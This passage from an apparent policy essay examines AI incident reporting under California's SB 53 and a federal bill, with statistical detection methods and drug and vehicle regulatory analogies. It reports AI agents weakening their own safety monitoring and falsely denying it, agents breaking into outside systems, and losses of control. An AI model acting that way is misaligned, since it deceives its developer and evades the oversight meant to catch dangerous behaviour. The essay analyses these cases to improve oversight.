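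In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because this covers conduct that "could" cause a breach, it would provide a real early warning. It would probably cover the Medicare breach, but it would not cover an agent that interfered only with its own developer's systems.

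### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, and that in one of them the agent made a false denial. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category in California's law could apply. The federal bill defines that category in nearly the same words.

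Whether either case qualifies depends partly on the order of events. Both texts require the model to use deception *to* subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that openly weakens monitoring because it believes it has permission does not deceive anyone. If it later lies about what it did, and the lie stops staff from repairing the monitoring, the better reading is that the lie subverts the monitoring by helping to keep it weak. A developer could still argue that the monitoring was already weaker before the lie.

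The conduct must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lapse in monitoring might meet this condition, because monitoring is one of the safeguards that would catch an escaping model. But a brief lapse during routine work may have changed the chance of a catastrophe very little. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that the increase was immaterial, it has no duty to tell anyone, so officials may never have a chance to challenge the decision.

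The federal bill offers another basis for requiring a report, because either case might count as a loss of control. A developer that cannot rely on its monitoring has lost some control of the model, though a court might decide that it has not lost enough. It would be simpler to make any confirmed, unauthorised weakening of safety monitoring reportable, regardless of the agent's honesty or the size of the risk.

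### What California's first summary may show

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the reports behind it are exempt from public records requests. As CalMatters notes, readers therefore won't learn which models were involved.

The summary could easily contain few incidents or none, even after a year in which agents broke into other organisations' computers. An empty summary would be weaker evidence of safety than System B's ten quiet years, because the law does not require companies to report most of the relevant events. In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI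 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed some incidents but left about two-thirds of them out of the public record.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The annual review of the law's definitions won't do this because it doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to change that definition itself.

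### Finding extra deaths in a large population

System A poses a different problem because the deaths it causes have already happened but are hard to tell apart from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose, to keep the statistics simple, that all 1,000 deaths it causes each year are suicides, and that without the system its users would die by suicide at 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. If these background deaths are independent, their standard deviation is roughly the square root of their expected number.

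| | 1 billion users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides expected without the system | 90,000 | 900 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 30 |
| Extra deaths at one in a million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extra deaths in standard deviations | 3.3 | 0.33 |

An excess of 3.3 standard deviations would rarely arise by chance, so an analyst with perfect data could detect it, though not in a count of deaths from all causes. An excess of 0.33 standard deviations is too small to distinguish from chance. The risk to each user is the same in both columns, but a service would need about 800 million users for the excess to reach three standard deviations in one year. A hundred smaller services could together cause the same 1,000 deaths without a detectable excess at any of them.

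The table assumes, however, that the analyst knows the background rate exactly. If the true rate could be 5% higher or lower, the expected number of suicides is uncertain by 4,500, which is much larger than both the excess and the random variation. Having more users doesn't make the excess easier to detect, because the error grows in proportion to their number, just as the excess does. Small changes in who uses the service also affect the number of suicides. If 2% of the billion users were replaced by people from a country with a rate of 14 per 100,000, about 1,000 more users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

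A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving a new version to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves, since the background rate should be the same in both. An extra annual risk of one in a million would cause 500 extra deaths a year among 500 million people, or about 1.7 standard deviations of the difference between the halves. This evidence would be suggestive after one year and fairly convincing after four, but it is unacceptable to wait four years to learn that an update kills people.

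Counting dangerous answers would be much faster. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 conversations about medical emergencies and expect dangerous advice in 2% of them, based on long experience with the old version. With a new version, the share rises to 2.2%. The 200 additional bad answers put the total about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and the developer could detect the increase within days of the update. It still wouldn't know how many people followed the advice, but it would have good reason to withdraw the update and file a report before anyone could measure a rise in deaths.

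### How drug and vehicle regulators handle it

Drug regulators also have to pick out a product's effects from ordinary illness. In the United States, manufacturers have 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and they send most other reports in periodic batches. Analysts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then look for reactions that turn up unusually often with one drug. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

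PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 40 of 2,000 reports about one chatbot concerned overdoses, compared with 100 of 20,000 about its rivals, the ratio would be 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

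This method doesn't require data on how many people use each product, but without that data it can't estimate how many people the product harmed. A widely reported lawsuit can also raise the ratio by prompting people to file reports about one company.

Reporting individual drug reactions works best when the reaction is otherwise rare. Doctors recognised thalidomide's effect on unborn babies in the early 1960s because the limb defects it caused were almost unheard of. Heart attacks are so common that individual reports did much less to reveal the risk from the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it as among those on a placebo. System A's deaths are more like those from Vioxx, so a regulator would need studies as well as reports. For drugs, the FDA can use Sentinel, a network in which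 insurers and health systems search their own records and generally return only summary results.

Vehicle regulators require crash reports without first settling what caused the crash. Under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes if the automated driving system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, whoever was at fault. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, and lets them report minor ones monthly.

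But the order does not collect how many miles the cars drove, so its reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A company with 100 crashes has a tenth the crash rate of one with 50 if its cars have driven twenty times as far. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because it knew its own mileage.

A similar rule for chatbots could require a report when a developer learns that a user died soon after asking about the symptoms or danger that led to their death. Officials would receive many reports of deaths that the chatbot did not contribute to. They would also need the chatbot equivalent of mileage, such as the number of conversations about chest pain or suicide.

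### Two tracks and what they would cost

These differences point to two sets of triggers. For rare disasters, developers would promptly report any event on a short list of warning events, such as theft of model weights, loss of control or unauthorised weakening of monitoring, whether or not anyone was hurt. For diffuse harm, they would regularly report rates of dangerous answers and suspected injuries, along with the amount of use, and file an urgent report when either rate rose by more than an agreed amount. A death the system had probably caused would still need its own report, since families and investigators should not have to wait for a statistical pattern.

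*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar division. Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of control would trigger escalation before anyone had confirmed harm, because there may be little time to intervene. For other incidents, officials would first check whether the event was part of a wider pattern and then judge its severity.

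The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents frontier developers, argues instead that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other warning signs. This is sensible for the great majority of anomalies. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, and no emergency office should have to read them. The argument is much less convincing for a confirmed break-in at another organisation. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, so a purely voluntary channel would probably miss many incidents.

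Reports of confirmed warning events need not overwhelm officials. If ten developers each reported 80 events a year, officials would receive about three per working day. Over-reporting is a greater risk when the trigger is a rise in the rate of a harm. An agency that tracked 200 kinds of harm and investigated every rise of two standard deviations would face about five false alarms each time it checked. Requiring a larger rise, or waiting for the same rise to appear twice, would reduce false alarms but delay some real warnings.

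Developers would also have a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Officials would strengthen that incentive if they treated a high number of reports as proof of carelessness. Aviation regulators are lenient with people who report promptly, and this could work for AI too if the law also required a minimum level of monitoring. The leniency should apply to the fine for the incident but not to victims' claims.

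Privacy is the harder problem for diffuse harm. To learn whether users died, someone has to link their conversations to medical or death records, and few conversations are more sensitive than those about suicide. A system like Sentinel could keep the two sets of records separate and release only totals, but many deaths would go unmatched because many users never give a chatbot their real names. People might also stop asking for help if they know someone may review their conversations. Reviewing a random sample with names removed would reduce that risk, and it is enough to measure how often chatbots give dangerous answers.

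Developers also have the only good figures on how people use their systems, and they may regard these figures as trade secrets. California already accepts confidential reports about the internal use of frontier models, so a state could collect usage figures the same way. Independent researchers would also need some access, because the rate of dangerous answers can depend heavily on which answers count as dangerous, and a developer that decides this alone can keep its rate below the trigger.
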